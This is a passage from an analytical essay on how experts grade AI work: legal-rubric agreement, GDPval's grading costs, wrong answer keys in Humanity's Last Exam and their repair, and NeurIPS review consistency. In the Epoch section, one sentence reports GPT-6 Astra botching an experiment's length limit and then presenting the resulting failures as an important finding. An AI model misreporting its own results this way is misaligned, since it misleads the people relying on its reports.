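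The reviewers also judged a finished list that another expert had edited. They did not write their own lists, so the 93.9% doesn't show how much the rubrics leave out.

Even so, 0.589 is well above the 0.24 to 0.36 estimated for physicians grading HealthBench answers. The physicians applied general criteria, while PRBench uses criteria written for individual questions. The higher figure supports the idea that specific criteria reduce disagreement, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to show by how much.

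Akyürek and colleagues also compared three model graders with the same experts:

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

They chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run. The two best models did about as well as a second expert. The models' small lead in the table shouldn't be taken to mean they did better, since the expert was slightly ahead on another measure of agreement.

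If the experts err independently and answers meet half the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 between them implies that each expert is right about 88% of the time. A grader that made no mistakes would then have a kappa of about 0.77 with each expert. By this estimate, the best model graders make mistakes about as often as the experts do.

The figures also combine the grades for GPT-5's answers with those for Claude's, so they can't show whether o4-mini, the grader, was more lenient with GPT-5's. OpenAI makes both o4-mini and GPT-5, which was among the top models on the test.

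### Waiting for a court

The homeowner would learn that the chatbot was wrong only if she sued too late and the builder objected. Courts eventually test some legal advice, but slowly and in an unrepresentative set of cases.

Ross's case shows the delay. If a lawyer had told the company before 2020 that it had a good fair use defence, a developer labelling that advice as right or wrong would have had to mark it uncertain in 2023, when Judge Bibas thought a jury could go either way. The label would have changed to wrong in 2025, when the same judge ruled against Ross without a jury, while calling the questions "novel and difficult". The appeal court agreed with him in 2026, but the Supreme Court could still reverse both rulings, so the label might change again even though the advice and the headnotes have stayed the same.

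The final result may not show whether the advice was good either. If the lawyer had put Ross's chances at 40%, the defeat is consistent with her estimate. Checking such a forecast requires many similar cases, and hers was the first of its kind to reach an appeals court.

Most legal advice never comes before a judge. A well-drafted clause prevents disputes, and when one does arise, the parties usually settle it privately. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why the remaining cases are unusual. Because a trial is expensive for both sides, they tend to settle when they agree on who would probably win, and go to court when the case is close enough for both to be hopeful. In the simplest version of the theory, plaintiffs win about half of these cases whether or not the law generally favours them. Actual win rates vary widely between types of case, partly because one side often knows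 more or has more to lose than the other, but the cases that reach judgment are still a selected group.

Suppose 1,000 contracts contain the same clause. Nobody disputes it in 980 of them, the parties settle a dispute over it in 18, and two go to court, where the clause fails once. A model trained only on published judgments would predict that the clause fails half the time. Counting the 980 undisputed contracts as successes would err in the other direction, because the clause may be invalid in some of them without anyone having noticed.

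The right answer also depends on the jurisdiction. A noncompete clause for an employee is void in California, with narrow exceptions, while courts in many other states enforce it if its terms are reasonable. A judgment from one state can therefore be a misleading training example for another. PRBench's tasks cover 47 US states and territories and 114 countries and dependencies, which makes the test realistic but leaves few questions for most of these places. Legal answer keys also go out of date when a legislature changes a rule or a higher court overturns one.

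### Checking citations by hand

Lawyers can check some legal answers without waiting for a court. If a research tool cites a case, a lawyer can look it up and see whether it exists and supports the tool's claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, putting just over 200 questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 and checking the answers by hand. Some questions contained a false assumption. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, when she had joined the majority.

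The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it:

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

A tool could have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. More than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete because the tool either declined to answer or gave no proper source. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%, although Westlaw's could search the collection its editors had spent more than a century building.

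With some 200 questions, each of these rates could be off by five to seven percentage points, so the difference between 17% and 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers chose many of the questions to be difficult, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer errors. The results describe products from 2024, and someone would have to do the same reading again for each new version.

The Stanford researchers checked the consistency of their coding and found 85.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.77. This kappa is higher than PRBench's 0.589, probably because the coders could settle many questions by opening the cited case. Graders of Microsoft's simulated consultations could similarly compare each diagnosis with a published one.

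Looking up citations is a good way to find false statements but a much worse way to find omissions, such as a decisive case missing from the tool's answer. To notice an omission, the checker has to know the area of law already or redo the research.

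## Professionals grading long work by hand

To judge a finished piece of work, such as a sales forecast with its spreadsheet or a new layout for a factory floor, someone who does that kind of work has to go through it. OpenAI paid professionals to do this for GDPval, a benchmark it released in 2025, and published how long the grading took and how often the graders agreed.

### Tasks from people's own jobs

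In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and industrial engineering. They started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. The tasks take about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less.

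The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, after a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Language models screened each task for obvious faults, such as missing files. A generalist then checked that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the files supplied. A third reviewer worked with the task's writer until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

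OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, to compare models with professionals. For each task, a grader from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with a low opinion of AI could therefore have ranked some work lower because a model produced it.

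### Two thousand hours per model

Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt:

220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 graders = 1,980 comparisons

A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At the $130 an hour that developers pay Mercor, this would cost about $260,000. For all seven models in the study, the total comes to nearly 14,000 hours and $1.8 million.

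The real total was probably lower, because a grader who ranks several deliverables together has to read the request and files only once. If one person could rank all seven models' attempts at a task in four hours, grading would take about 1,100 hours per model. But graders averaged 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, and at that speed 1,980 separate comparisons would take 3,600 hours.

Grading one model this way can take longer than doing the tasks. Nine comparisons take more than nine hours per task, while the professionals took an average of 6.7 hours to do each task by one of the paper's calculations and 9.5 hours by another. The grading must also be repeated for every new model, while the professionals had to do each task only once.

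Nine verdicts on one task also give less information than verdicts on nine different tasks. For a model that won about half its comparisons, the margin of error would be about seven points either way if all nine verdicts on a task always matched, and about two points if they were unrelated. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Adding tasks would narrow it faster than adding verdicts, but someone would have to write and review the new tasks.

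The time that grading takes also limits how much a professional can gain from using a model at work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider someone who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. For GPT-5, whose work beat the professional's 39% of the time, the expected time is:

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

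4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but the time needed to review and repair that work reduced the saving to 44 minutes out of 404. A professional would have been faster working alone than with GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time. Even if a model always won, the professional would still spend nearly two hours checking its work, and so would finish only about 3.6 times faster than working alone.

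This calculation somewhat understates the models' usefulness. The 109 minutes included reading a rival deliverable, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, and she would probably get faster with practice. People's work often needs review too. But the calculation leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that she fails to notice.

### An automated grader five points behind

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to compare deliverables in the same way. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between two graders' verdicts from 1. If one grader chose the model and the other called a tie, for example, their agreement was 0.5. By this measure, agreement averaged 71% between two professionals and 66% between the automated grader and a professional.

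The gap is larger than it looks because random grading would already produce 50% agreement. Above that level, the automated grader's agreement with professionals is about a quarter lower than the professionals' agreement with each other. If ties are ignored and errors are independent, these figures mean that a professional picks the better work about 82% of the time and the automated grader about 74%.

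It matters more whether the automated grader's errors favour particular models. Suppose two equally good models should each beat the professional on 40% of tasks. If the grader wrongly marks 5% of the first model's comparisons as wins and 5% of the second's as losses, it will report win rates of 45% and 35%, even though it judges 95% of each model's comparisons correctly. If the grader's errors for each model were instead split evenly between false wins and false losses, they would cancel out and both models would score 40%.

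OpenAI's grader may have a bias of this kind. It matched the professionals less well on work from OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' known preference for their own answers. Professionals also agreed with each other less often about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a person's, so favouritism may not explain all of the decline. Lower agreement also doesn't show whether the grader's errors favoured OpenAI's models. Still, a developer that used this grader to choose between its own model and a competitor's could easily be misled.

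The automated grader also couldn't handle 12 of the 220 tasks, including programming tasks that needed languages other than Python, so OpenAI excluded them. Missing fonts could change how a document looked, and the grader handled sounds other than speech poorly. For these reasons, OpenAI recommended human grading and offered the automated grader only as a cheaper approximation.

Developers also need expert grades to find out how good an automated grader is. RAND, a US research organisation, compared five ways of having a language model grade work against a rubric, using four benchmarks that experts had already graded. A developer who moves into a new field has to pay for some expert grading before testing an automated grader there.

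### What the 2025 scores measured

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original study. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Models won most often on tasks that took a person less than two hours.

Appearance affected the results. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also included checking the work for correctness, so better formatting may not explain the whole improvement.

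A win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. OpenAI therefore asked other professionals to review GPT-5's losing work. They most often judged it usable but not as good as the person's. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, with roughly 3% catastrophic, meaning the work had faults such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better.

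GDPval leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult, because OpenAI excluded tasks that relied heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle those parts of a job. The requests were also unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

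These scores are now out of date, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable hand-graded result for the models of late 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions gives a score of 1,932 for Claude Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That figure isn't a percentage of comparisons won against professionals, so it can't be compared with the 47.6%. A language model probably did the grading, since few organisations could afford 2,000 expert hours for each new release.

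Another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, gives models real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark was released. Fable 5 is much newer than Claude Opus 4.1, but its score here is only a third as high, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the use of human graders.

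### Epoch AI grades work it would use

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, where the graders know exactly what the result is for. In the October round, six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

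Epoch scored the models' work against the criteria it would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that it would be happy to hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and stress that Epoch would still have sent every task with such a score back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who checked only whether the report had a clear main finding might have given it credit.

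This standard is stricter than GDPval's. A model wins a GDPval comparison if its work is better than one professional's, even if both need correcting, but it fails an Epoch task if any important part is missing. A model could win half its GDPval comparisons and still produce nothing that an employer would accept without changes.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. These included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the index combines results from many benchmarks into one number and gives more weight to harder ones. Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, whereas much of Epoch's work involves deciding which experiment to run or which result deserves a reader's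 attention. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. An average that includes a lot of mathematics may be a poor guide for an organisation that mostly needs charts and reports.

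An average over 11 tasks can also depend on luck. If every task counts equally, a model could gain 18 points on another by succeeding completely on just two tasks where the other scored zero. With one attempt per task, evaluators can't tell whether that difference would persist if both models repeated the tasks.

Organisations also disagree about which kinds of work to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy and prefer fields where they expect the most advanced models to make the biggest difference. This makes sensible use of scarce expert hours if the aim is to follow the best models, but it is less informative about ordinary office work.

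Epoch's staff have an advantage over outside graders because they know which details matter to their readers and would have to fix any mistakes themselves. But they share a house style. Hong and colleagues fault Fable 5.1 for a cluttered chart and prefer a simpler one by an Epoch designer. Another organisation might want the extra detail, and agreement among Epoch's staff wouldn't reveal that difference in preference. Staff might also be strict with a model that could replace them. However, Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and now partly automates that work.

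Outside professionals would be a better check on these biases than a model grader, which might favour its own work. If two professionals each spent two hours on each of the 66 results (six models on 11 tasks), the grading would take 264 hours and cost about $34,000 at Mercor's prices. Epoch would first have to explain what it wants from a report, and some of that may be hard to put into words.

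## Wrong and uncertain answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Grading one model's GDPval work by hand takes about 2,000 hours. A test with an answer key avoids this work, but only works if the key is right. Later checkers rejected or couldn't confirm many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions released in 2025.

### Questions that defeated the models

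*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the test. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test. Among the other questions, one asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms end in a consonant, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

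The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer each question before it went to a human reviewer. An exact-answer question advanced only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question advanced if no more than one model answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this stage. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and narrow them to 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set from those candidates.

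The reviewers mostly checked that a question was clear and followed the guidelines. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. At Mercor's price of $130 an hour, five minutes of checking would cost about $11. The prizes averaged $200 per question across the 2,500 questions. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

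### Why the filter collects wrong keys

A model "fails" a question when its answer differs from the key. The question may be hard or the key may be wrong, and the filter doesn't distinguish between the two. A question writer who gets the key wrong sees every model fail, and so has good reason to think the question is excellent.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. If models fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 190 of those. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the author to match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%:

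50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

The problem gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions:

| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 5% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

If models fail 20% of the sound questions, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 faulty ones, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the share of faulty questions back to 5%.

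A similar estimate is possible from HLE's numbers. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those reached reviewers, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions reviewers received, or 27%. This is very rough, since authors may have tried several versions of the same question and reviewers later dropped more than half of the questions. But it shows that fairly careful authors could still produce a test with many errors.

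### FutureHouse checks the chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific papers, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of these agents, Crow, and independent experts to compare the official answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

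One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key said oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A trick question like this passes the filter easily, because the filter keeps questions that models get wrong, and a model that gives the textbook answer is marked wrong.

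The organisers replied in later versions of their paper. They had several experts recheck a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, which they say is closer to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

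The organisers are right that counting every objection exaggerates the problem. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound questions, independently of one another, 14% of sound questions will draw at least one objection. But the organisers' procedure let question authors defend their answers, and an author has a reputation and perhaps a prize to protect. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker. FutureHouse's 30% includes only answers that published evidence contradicted, not those it merely failed to confirm. If only the author's own unpublished experiments support an answer, nobody else can tell whether it is right.

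To check the test as a whole, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions. They fixed or removed questions with the kinds of fault this exposed, then repeated the exercise with another 200. They finally estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, that estimate could be off by about five percentage points either way.

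### Repairing the exam

In February 2026 a team from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, published a corrected version of the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited experts through two outside suppliers, and in-house specialists made the final decisions. Most of the experts had a master's degree or a doctorate in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science.

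The team first identified the questions that were usable without changes. Outside experts separately judged each question, its answer and the question writer's worked solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and another model compared their answers with the key. If the models repeatedly failed a question, experts could recheck it for a missing condition or a wrong key. The team did not treat agreement between models as proof that a key was right. In-house reviewers accepted a question only when they had positive evidence that both it and its answer were sound, and 668 questions passed.

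In the next stage, the team tried to repair faulty questions without changing what each one tested. The two outside groups independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

Some of the corrections are easy to defend. In one medical question, a patient's eye muscles were paralysed, and the damage was in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem, according to the answer key. The experts changed the answer to the midbrain, which contains the cells that control those muscles. They also worked out small cases of a mathematics problem and found that a formula in the answer key failed for them.

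Other corrections are more debatable. One changed the answer to a question about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because a chip's calculations differ slightly between drafting and checking. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer running the test on real hardware might well see the lower rate, and HLE's organisers wanted to include this kind of practical knowledge.

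### What happened to the scores

Zhai and colleagues report that models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. They ran each model five times on the text-only questions, with these results:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
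|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections barely affected the ranking, although they narrowed some of the gaps. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

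The figure of 1,143 revised questions overstates the number of wrong keys, because many had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The scores give a better idea of how many mattered. If the gain on the whole exam came entirely from the changed questions, GPT-5.2's results imply that these made up about a quarter of it:

9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

The figures for the other models are between 24% and 29%. A quarter is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but some of the changes only fixed notation. In computer science, for example, nearly all the faults in the wording of questions were in notation or terminology.

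Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. The organisers had found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Some of its confident answers to these questions had been right but marked wrong.

### Do the corrections favour models?

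Alibaba has an interest in how its own models score, but the results show no sign that it favoured them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

Using models to find errors is a bigger concern because it directs attention to questions that models fail, so a wrong key that models agree with is more likely to go unnoticed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used a simpler version of the method. It rechecked every multiple-choice exam question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard or depended on images or on other questions. Model failures can therefore point to wrong keys but don't prove that a key is wrong. This check would also have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

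Models may also have influenced the repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the decisions and used model answers only as supporting evidence. But they also published instructions for a model to propose a correction after seeing earlier models' answers, and for a model to choose between three repairs as "the final adjudicator". As with the machine drafts for JHealthBench-L, experts may have accepted some of the models' proposals too readily.

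The scores are consistent with this worry. Models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest of the exam. If 26% of the questions changed, Grok 4.1's original scores imply that it answered about 24% of the others correctly:

(19.9 − 0.26 × 8.3) / 0.74 ≈ 24%

It scored 43% on the repaired questions. This could mean that the new keys are biased towards answers that models tend to give. But the original filter would produce the same pattern, because a question that passed it due to a wrong key was not necessarily hard. The other questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

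I think most of the corrections are probably genuine. Even GPT-5.2 got only about half of the repaired questions right, so the experts can't simply have adopted the models' usual answers. A better test would have specialists solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing either key or any model's answer. They should also solve some questions on which models agreed with the original key, to find errors that models share. Zhai and colleagues report no such test and don't say how often their two outside groups agreed.

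### 689 questions without a checker

Zhai and colleagues classified a question as uncertain if settling it required unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source or knowledge that their team lacked, or if their experts couldn't agree. They tagged each uncertain question with the expertise needed to resolve it.

The uncertain labels partly reflect the limits of the team's expertise. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the exam's "other" category, which make up about 22% of HLE (some 550 questions), could only pass unchanged or be labelled uncertain. Among questions that didn't pass unchanged, reviewers judged 60% of the mathematics answers right and 37% wrong, but they were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering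 and the humanities. An uncertain label may just mean that nobody on the team knew the field, and the right specialist might settle some of these questions in minutes.

Checking a question written by someone with rare knowledge takes a second person with the same knowledge. The Psalms question names four scholars whose research the answer should follow. Few people know that research well enough to check the answer, and some of them may know the question's author.

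If two specialists each spent three hours on every uncertain question, the work would take about 4,100 hours and cost a modest $540,000 at Mercor's prices, slightly more than HLE's prize fund. But someone would have to find specialists in many fields and persuade each to do a few hours' work. Data companies usually recruit many people for one kind of task, which is easier. HLE's own contributors are an obvious place to start, since many could check questions in neighbouring fields.

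### How high can a model score?

The models that HLE's organisers used to filter questions scored very low on the finished test. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The leaderboard uses 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam. Nobody appears to have published scores for either Claude model on the corrected version. If Fable 5 gained as much as the models that Zhai and colleagues tested, it would score between 63% and 67%.

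A perfect model would score below 100% on the original exam, because some answers in the key are wrong. If it were marked wrong on every question that Alibaba's team changed, it would score about 74%. The limit may be a few points higher, since some changes were minor and models had matched 8–20% of the old answers, but wrong keys among the uncertain questions would lower it. A score of 90% would be a reason to suspect that a model had learned the faulty answers in training, since the exam is public.

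The organisers call this limit the "noise ceiling" and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach it. If they still select new questions by testing them on current models, those questions will need much more careful checking than the first set. The models will answer more of the sound questions correctly, so more of these will be filtered out and a larger share of the remaining questions will be faulty.

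## Judging research papers and ideas

Many of the disputed questions in Humanity's Last Exam lacked review by a second person who knew the field. Academic conferences and journals routinely find such people for peer review, in which researchers read a colleague's unpublished paper, score it and write down what is wrong with it. These reviews are valuable as expert feedback because they include the reasons for each verdict and cover failures as well as successes.

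These reviews also cost AI developers nothing. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021, and more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers judged them. Almost every paper got at least three reviews. If each review took three hours, the reviewers worked about 79,000 hours, which would cost about $10 million at the $130 an hour that developers pay Mercor. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors choose to release them. The public record therefore lacks many reviews that explain why a paper wasn't good enough.

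### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Their successors repeated it on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results of the second experiment and compare them with the first:

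| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees' decisions differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Difference expected if both accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had run the process again. For 2021, agreement beyond chance was modest:

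kappa = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

This is similar to the figures for physicians grading chatbot answers. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreement. Without those papers, the committees differed on 26.6%.

The committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 of the papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

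Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers to read the other committee's reviews, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. The senior reviewers considered the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

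The experiment may overstate the disagreement a little, because authors knew that their paper had two sets of reviews and some focused on answering the more favourable set. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher score. Authors' own judgments are not a better standard, since co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

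### Predicting a reviewer's score

A developer could train a model to predict reviewers' scores and then use it to judge new papers or reward another model for writing better ones. The NeurIPS experiments show how well such a model could do. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. If each score combines something both committees recognise with independent noise, a model that captured the common part perfectly would have a correlation with one committee's scores of:

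√0.59 ≈ 0.77

A model that reached 0.59 would already predict a committee's scores as well as a second committee does.

Predicting decisions is an even worse test. The committees accepted 22.7% of the papers, so a program that rejected every paper would match a committee's decisions 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the second committee did (77.0%).

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate where the noise comes from. They split each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that particular paper. These parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was therefore personal opinion. Averaging three reviews should cancel much of it. If the three opinions were independent, the correlation between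 two committees would be:

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and influence one another, so part of their agreement reflects the group's opinion rather than the paper's quality.

Random noise matters less in training, as Google found with its retinal photographs. But the model would still learn whatever preferences most reviewers share, good or bad. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

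Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years later as a measure of quality. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other publications, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best. The low correlation among accepted papers may partly reflect how similar their scores were, and citations measure attention as much as quality. Still, a model trained on these scores would probably be more useful for finding bad papers than for choosing between good ones.

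A shared model would also remove a safeguard. An author whose paper one committee rejects can submit it elsewhere, to reviewers with different tastes. If every conference used the same model, a good paper of a kind that the model scored too low would be rejected everywhere.

The written comments may be more useful to a developer than the scores. If a reviewer says that a proof contains an error, another expert can check whether it does, but a score of five out of ten includes no specific claim to check.

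### A hundred hours later

Research ideas are harder to judge than finished papers because reviewers have to guess the results instead of seeing them. A Stanford team has measured how inaccurate these guesses are.

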